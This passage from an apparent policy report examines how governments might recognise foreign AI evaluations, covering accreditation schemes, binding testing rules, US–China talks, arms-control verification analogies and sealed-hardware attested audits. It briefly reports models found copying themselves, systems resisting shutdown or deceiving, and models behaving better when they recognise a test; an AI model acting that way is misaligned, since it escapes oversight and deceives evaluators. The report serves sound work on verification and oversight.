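The code's conditions for evaluators concern expertise, security and confidentiality, so a foreign evaluator can qualify. The AI Office has already invited Concordia AI to a workshop on what it should require of evaluators. In principle, an American company could hire a Chinese evaluator and submit the results to the AI Office. The office would still judge the evidence itself, so this would fall far short of accepting a Chinese government verdict.

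### Plans to accredit AI testers

Singapore has proposed a system closer to the one that made foreign tests of electronics acceptable. Its 2024 framework for generative AI suggests a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, a way to accredit testers. The government has since published detailed testing tools, including one that lists specific technical attacks. According to Schwab and colleagues, neither the framework nor the tools are binding.

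Other jurisdictions are copying accreditation from older fields. In 2026, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, set up a certification scheme for AI systems that process personal data. Its data protection commissioner already had the power to accredit certifiers. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, but neither has passed.

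Accreditation would show a buyer in Nairobi that an auditor in Singapore is competent, but it wouldn't determine what a model has to do to pass. Schwab and colleagues found that most countries haven't decided this either. Their data cover laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 20 jurisdictions that have no developer of frontier models, including the EU as a whole. The great majority of the provisions that call for safety testing name no benchmark, threshold or condition for failure.

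Even within one country, researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) describes how researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. A foreign government that wanted to accept China's evaluation of these models would have had to choose between the two findings.

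### Recognition needs a required test

Few countries require AI models to be tested, so there are few domestic tests that a foreign result could replace. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. The categories below overlap because some provisions offer a choice of evaluator.

| Type of provision | Number out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Lets the company or agency assess itself | 90 |
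| Gives the evaluation to a national authority | 30 |
| Allows an independent third party to do it | 30 |
| Is in binding law | 6 |

Only two of the six binding provisions, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's 2025 framework law on AI, require developers to test their own models. The others include a rule for Brazilian courts that use AI.

Schwab and colleagues did not record whether any jurisdiction accepts foreign test results, so their study can't rule it out. Acceptance could also be written into a contract or an unpublished agreement between institutes. But the study does show that developers would seldom need their foreign results recognized. Canada, for example, has no binding evaluation that a company selling a model there could avoid by submitting a British report.

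The EU and South Korea don't cover the same models either. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can dispute this. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions, on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore exceeds the EU's threshold but falls outside South Korea's category. Even if the two governments recognised each other's evaluation results, South Korea might not have required any for this model.

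Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can enforce its findings. The others were set up to measure and advise. UK AISI, for instance, has no statutory mandate and tests only models that companies choose to submit. If it found a serious danger, it could publish the result or warn the developer, but not order a change.

The Network's membership doesn't match this list. India and Switzerland have evaluation bodies but are not members. Kenya is a member but is not among the study's eleven, and its AI commissioner has only been proposed in a bill.

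Schwab and colleagues describe one way a finding could have an effect abroad. A country without enforcement powers could share its records of serious incidents with the EU's AI Office, which can ask developers for information, run its own evaluations and restrict a model's sale in the EU. A British or Kenyan finding could therefore lead the AI Office to act. But the office has few staff for such a large job, and the EU has only promised to fund its own evaluation capacity by 2027.

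### Government buyers

Government buyers could use foreign evaluation results sooner than regulators could. Japan's 2026 guideline for purchasing generative AI calls for suppliers to provide evidence of testing, including checks before a system goes into use and after major model updates. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to complete an assessment that covers whether an AI system resists being shut down or deceives people. Both focus on the system rather than the supplier's nationality, so a government buyer could accept a good foreign evaluation as part of the evidence without a treaty.

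Schwab and colleagues distinguish such requirements from rules that favour domestic suppliers, and found none of the latter in their sample. The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models want a third type of rule, which would bar Chinese models from American federal contract work. They would also seek common rules with allies. Under such a ban, no test result could help a Chinese developer, whoever ran the test. If Japan joined the ban, it would have to drop the neutrality of its own guideline.

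### Who can see unreleased models

American agencies gained earlier access to frontier models in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give them access up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

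Allied governments would have difficulty relying on these tests. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A Canadian official who learns that a model has passed can't tell which tests it passed, how hard they were or what would have counted as failing. A model's release after government testing is some evidence that American officials found nothing intolerable, but they were judging what was tolerable for the United States.

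Bello argues that Canada and the EU should jointly demand access to models that are closed to them. Developers often don't release their most capable models but use them internally, including to speed up AI research. The EU's legal powers are of limited help because a regulator can't evaluate a model it doesn't know exists.

Some countries, including Britain, make their own arrangements with developers. In June 2026, South Korea became the fourth country to form an AI security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). Such deals make a country less dependent on the American government's evaluation results, but it still depends on an American company. OpenAI can choose which governments to work with, and a small country has little to offer in return.

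Finland and Norway have proposed a collective alternative, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They want an institution that could bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Supporters come from 29 countries and the European Commission, and include Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney.

Bello objects that governments can't respond to a threshold they haven't defined together and don't know a model has crossed. Companies now mostly set their own thresholds and can change them. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that a new model already met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons under "a very literal reading", but said the model didn't pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold the following month. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but another country could hardly base an international alarm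 on a threshold that the developer can change.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held one official dialogue on AI in May 2024, and later that year agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume talks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

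The Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments have an interest in that, and they would need some agreement on which models are powerful enough to worry about. Evaluations could identify those models, but Bessent did not mention them.

Chinese scholar Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow topics, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested that both sides share evaluation methods and techniques for simulated attacks. She also said China would not accept review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". These are personal views, not government policy, but Cai's condition would rule out China simply accepting CAISI's verdicts.

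The United States is no more accommodating. CAISI's duties include promoting American dominance of international standards, and the US government is unlikely to accept a test that CAICT designed around Chinese content rules. The two governments could more easily exchange methods, because neither would have to endorse the other's conclusions.

The talks have since moved towards incidents and military uses. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree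 on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

A channel for reporting incidents may still help with evaluation. If a Chinese laboratory warned American officials that a model had attacked real computers during a test, the officials could check parts of the account against their own records. Over time, accurate warnings would give each side evidence of how honestly the other reports bad news.

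### Offers from Britain, China and Microsoft

Britain hopes to bring the United States and China into the same agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The G20, a group of major economies, includes both countries, so it avoids the International Network's main gap. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (prime minister's office, 2026).

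The phrase "independent checks" is the only part of the compact that clearly concerns testing, and governments could interpret it differently. China could count an assessment by CAICT as independent because CAICT doesn't work for the developer. An American official would probably say CAICT isn't independent of the Chinese state, and a Chinese official could say the same of CAISI and the American state. Britain would have to negotiate who counts as independent before the compact could help anyone rely on a foreign test.

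Britain is also working on technical practices that could later become formal standards. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described this work and listed CAISI, under its new name, as a partner. The paper said the institute did not want to impose requirements on developers. Agreed practices would make British and American evaluations easier to compare, but without requirements, developers could still decline to be evaluated.

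In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would help countries align their governance rules and technical standards while respecting national differences. Countries need shared standards before they can recognise each other's evaluations. But a host country can strongly influence an organisation's agenda, as *Safer together* warned when it considered basing the Network's secretariat permanently in one country. American officials would worry about China's influence over an organisation based in Shanghai, just as Chinese officials worry about American influence over standards written in Washington.

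The clearest recent proposal for recognition is Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December. It calls on governments to run joint tests and agree on how to specify evaluations, what evidence to require and what qualifications evaluators need. Governments could then recognise credible foreign assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent.

Microsoft would benefit from this because it sells AI in many countries and would rather go through each test once, but small countries without testers would benefit too. Governments would still have to decide what counts as "equivalent", which is the hardest part. The EU withdrew its recognition of five countries' credit rating rules when its own became stricter, and AI testing methods change much faster than financial regulation.

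Microsoft also wants governments to require testing before the most advanced models are released. This could do more to get countries to accept each other's evaluations than another statement of shared principles. If the United States, the European Union and Japan each required a test before release, three sets of testers would have to examine every new model, which would give developers and governments a reason to decide which results they could share.

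## Can AI tests be designed so that rivals need not trust the tester?

Rivals could agree on an AI model's test score without trusting each other to run the test. Cryptography and sealed hardware make this possible in principle, and researchers have shown it working on a small model. Current hardware may not be secure enough to stop a determined government from cheating. Even with secure hardware, rivals could disagree about which scores count as safe. Something similar happened in arms control, when rival governments accepted the same measurements and drew opposite conclusions from them.

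### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they sent through the ground. During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place monitoring stations around each country's main test site. Cochran (1987) recounts in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station in Kazakhstan opened on July 9. By the end of August, scientists from both countries were jointly running three stations about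 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

Both governments restricted the project. After Soviet nuclear testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station before a test to shut down and seal the instruments. Delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time at first. The US government limited visits by Soviet scientists to seven days and barred them from the American stations unless they first watched a demonstration of its preferred measuring method.

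The stations were useful even without recording Soviet tests, because they could record American ones. Seismic waves weaken by the same amount whether they travel from Nevada to Kazakhstan or the other way, and the US government knew the size of its own explosions. The recordings could therefore help the government interpret signals from Soviet tests.

Interpretation was what the two governments disagreed about. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so from far away an explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger than an equal one in Nevada. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, American analysts used a formula of this form:

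magnitude = A + B × log(size of explosion) + site correction

A and B are constants from past tests. Without the site correction, the formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska. In 1977 a US Air Force panel accepted that Soviet tests needed a correction, but chose one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating their size. If the rock in Kazakhstan made explosions look twice as large, half the correction would leave a legal 150-kiloton test looking like 212 kilotons.

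Both sides could therefore accept every seismic recording and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine blame American officials who opposed a complete test ban and, they say, exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Paine worked for the NRDC, which wanted a ban, but a joint experiment in 1988 supports their criticism. The American method, which tracks how fast the shock wave crushes a buried cable, measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet instruments, of a kind American specialists had called unreliable, measured it at 140 kilotons. American officials insisted that the test was legal.

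AI raters similarly convert scores into verdicts. Rivals would have less to argue about if they agreed on how to do this before either saw a result.

### Two small tremors near Lop Nur

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a worldwide monitoring network and shares its data with member governments. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. An American official said the alleged test had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the accusation.

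CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. But the network can identify nuclear tests only if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. The organisation said that the data alone could not establish the cause, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Ben Dando of the Norwegian monitoring group NORSAR said that the mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural cause remained possible (Connecticut Public, 2026). CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test* found that satellite images didn't settle the matter either.

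The American and CTBTO accounts both describe seismic activity but differ on whether anyone can tell what caused it. The test-ban treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site, but it has not entered into force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

AI tests have a detection limit too. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, a test of 200 attempts will miss it 82% of the time. A rater that reports its detection limit along with the result, as the CTBTO did, makes it harder for either side to claim that finding no dangerous behavior proves there is none.

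### Sarin in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) divides its samples between at least two approved laboratories, so no single country's chemists decide the result. After an attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the laboratories found sarin, a nerve agent, even in samples the Syrian government had supplied.

That October, a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the conclusion. It complained that the investigators had not visited the town and argued that someone had set off the sarin on the ground rather than dropping it from an aircraft. In November it vetoed an extension of the investigation.

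In 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible, despite Russian opposition. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack that had killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. This time Russia also disputed the evidence, calling the attack staged, and two former inspectors said the OPCW had left out contrary findings. The OPCW replied that the two had seen only part of the evidence.

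Dividing the samples gave both sides the same chemical results, but those results could not show who had released the sarin. Similarly, an AI institute can measure how often a model helps with cyberattacks, but its results can't establish whether the developer, the company hosting the model or the attacker is to blame for a particular attack. Governments could reduce the pressure on a shared testing body by leaving judgments about blame to someone else.

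### How a checkable AI test would work

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to test a closed American model. The Chinese institute fears that the developer will submit an unusually safe version, and the developer fears that the institute will steal the model.

1. **Fix the questions.** Each institute writes half of the questions, and they agree on the marking program and settings. Each then publishes a cryptographic hash of its questions. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one comma changes the hash, and nobody can practically create a different file with the same one. Each institute adds random text to its file, so that outsiders can't guess the questions and check their guesses.
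2. **Fix the model.** The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and of the code that runs them. Only then do the institutes show each other their questions and remove any that break rules they agreed earlier. They publish a hash of the final list. By this stage, even if a friendly institute leaks the questions, the developer can't train the model on them without changing its hash.
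3. **Load both into sealed hardware.** A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what happens inside. Both sides inspect the hardware and the program beforehand. The chip then produces an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. The signature comes from a secret key inside the chip, and anyone can check it with a matching public key.
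4. **Run the test.** The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the institutes do the same with the questions. The program checks both against the published hashes, runs the test and releases only the final score.
5. **Sign the result.** The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the two hashes. Both institutes receive it, and a copy goes into a public log that nobody can secretly edit.

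A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits of information. Even a small model's weights take up billions of bits, so a dishonest tester could leak almost none of them through the score.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) proposed much of this design in *Attestable Audits* and built a working version with Amazon's sealed hardware. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The model had to run on an ordinary processor rather than the graphics chips that AI companies use, which made it very slow.

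| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, not sealed | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip, not sealed | $0.12 | 202 |

Sealing the test roughly doubled its cost, to about 48 times the cost of running it on a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the unsealed processor with the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. They expect graphics chips with built-in sealing to cut the extra cost to as little as five times.

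### What works now

A sealed test of a small model already works, and larger trials have begun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted confidential evaluations. But companies built sealed hardware mainly to protect customers' data, and an intelligence agency with physical access to the machine is much harder to keep out than an ordinary thief.

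In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered the basic method "mostly solved in principle". They estimated that a reliable way to prove that the tested model is also the one in use was one to four years away. Nvidia's sealed mode then worked with only one chip at a time, and the largest models need more. They warned that secure tests between rival governments could take several years longer if existing chips turned out to have unrepairable flaws.

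The parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, usually an American company for leading AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each side can rely on the one it trusts. This makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. If an American and a Chinese chip each had an independent 10% chance of a fatal weakness, the chance that someone could forge both results would be 1%, but the chance that at least one chip could leak the model would be 19%.

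*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design that does not need a chip both sides trust. A separate device would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could later check it against what the operator declared. The design is still only an outline.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for AI agreements. One relies on security features inside chips, two on monitoring devices attached to chips, and three on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that punishes informants.

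More than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries discussed AI safety research in Singapore in May 2026. People from CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the joint conclusions. They agreed that secure testing facilities are possible but that developers and governments have been slow to build them, and that existing tests can't rule out a given dangerous ability.

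In the meantime, giving inspectors access can replace some of the technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting foreign inspectors watch a developer run its own tests. The inspectors would need to see enough to be sure that the developer was testing the right model, but not enough to copy it.

### What a signed score leaves open

Sealed hardware signs whatever score a test produces, even if it is wrong. A sealed test would have certified Singapore's mistaken mathematics score for Llama and hidden the answers Llama gave, which helped the institutes find the mistake.

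A signed score also applies only to the model with that hash. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A developer could run its public service in sealed hardware too, so users could check that they were talking to the tested model. An institute could more cheaply send some of the test questions to the public service and see whether the answers had changed. Neither check would reveal a more dangerous model that the company used only internally.

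Even the right model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a hash can't detect that.

Secrecy limits what testers can examine as well as what they can publish. Scher and Thiergart note that a thorough evaluation may require testers to retrain the model or study its internal workings, which is hard to do without exposing the weights. Questions about making weapons have to stay secret even after the test. The institutes can publish the harmless questions, and if each question has its own hash, anyone can confirm that the institutes chose those questions beforehand. To check the dangerous questions, outsiders would have to rely on experts whom both governments had cleared.

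No procedure settles what counts as safe. Baker and colleagues note that proving a model scored below some limit doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger. Suppose both institutes accept that a model helped with 8% of malicious requests. One government might tolerate that because the answers contained nothing new, while the other might ban the model because one answer described a working attack. They could then argue about policy without accusing each other of faking the test.

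### Cheaper ways to reduce distrust

Four simpler arrangements could start without new chips.

| Arrangement | Suspicion it removes | Suspicion it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning published tests | The rater invented or altered its results | The rater chose tests that suited its side |
| Paired testing by rival institutes | A hostile tester set the model up badly | One side held back its best methods |
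| Mixed-nationality panel | One country's experts decided what the evidence means | Whoever collected the evidence did it badly |
| Neutral host | One side tampered with the machines or copied the model | The host gave in to pressure |

**Reruns** are the cheapest way to check a rating. If a rater publishes its questions, settings and the model's answers, anyone can repeat the test on an open-weight model. A sceptic needs to repeat only a sample: if the rater had falsified 5% of the answers, a random check of 60 would catch at least one of them 95% of the time. Small differences between chips can change a model's wording, so both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as the same answer. Reruns help much less when the questions are private or the model is closed.

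In paired testing, two rival institutes test the same model to the same plan and publish their results together. CAISI and CAICT could start with GLM-5.3, since both can download it. Suppose each sends the model 400 malicious requests and it complies with about 30%. Their results could easily differ by up to six percentage points by chance. They could agree to treat any larger gap as a fault and exchange code and logs until they found the cause.

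A second measurement also improves accuracy if its errors are independent of the first's. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that two seismic methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.6. The institutes would probably begin with jailbreaks and hijacking, because neither would want to show a rival its best techniques for getting a model to attack computers.

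**Mixed panels** address distrust of the tester's judgment. The best-known example in AI is the International AI Safety Report, a review of scientific research chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments. Singer and Munga (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describe the 2026 edition as the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. The report summarises evidence about AI in general and doesn't grade individual models, so governments have less reason to fight over it than over a ranking.

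A panel that issued ratings would need a voting rule that limits the effect of bias, such as using the median (the middle grade) instead of the average. For example, three American, three Chinese and three other reviewers might grade a Chinese model out of ten. If the Americans all give it 2, the Chinese all give it 8, and the others give it 4, 5 and 6, both the average and the median are 5. If the Americans cut their grades to 0, the average falls to 4.3 but the median stays at 5. The panel should also publish each reviewer's grades, which the AI Safety Index doesn't do.

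A **neutral host** would keep the machines in a country that neither side controls. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it already brings Chinese and Western researchers together and its institute has experience with joint testing. An American developer may still refuse to send its weights abroad. The US government might also forbid the transfer, since it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

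Singapore also depends on trade with both countries and hosts visiting American warships, so Chinese officials might question how neutral it would be in a crisis. Its guarantee would be stronger if American and Chinese staff watched the machines together, as American and Soviet scientists did at the stations in Kazakhstan.
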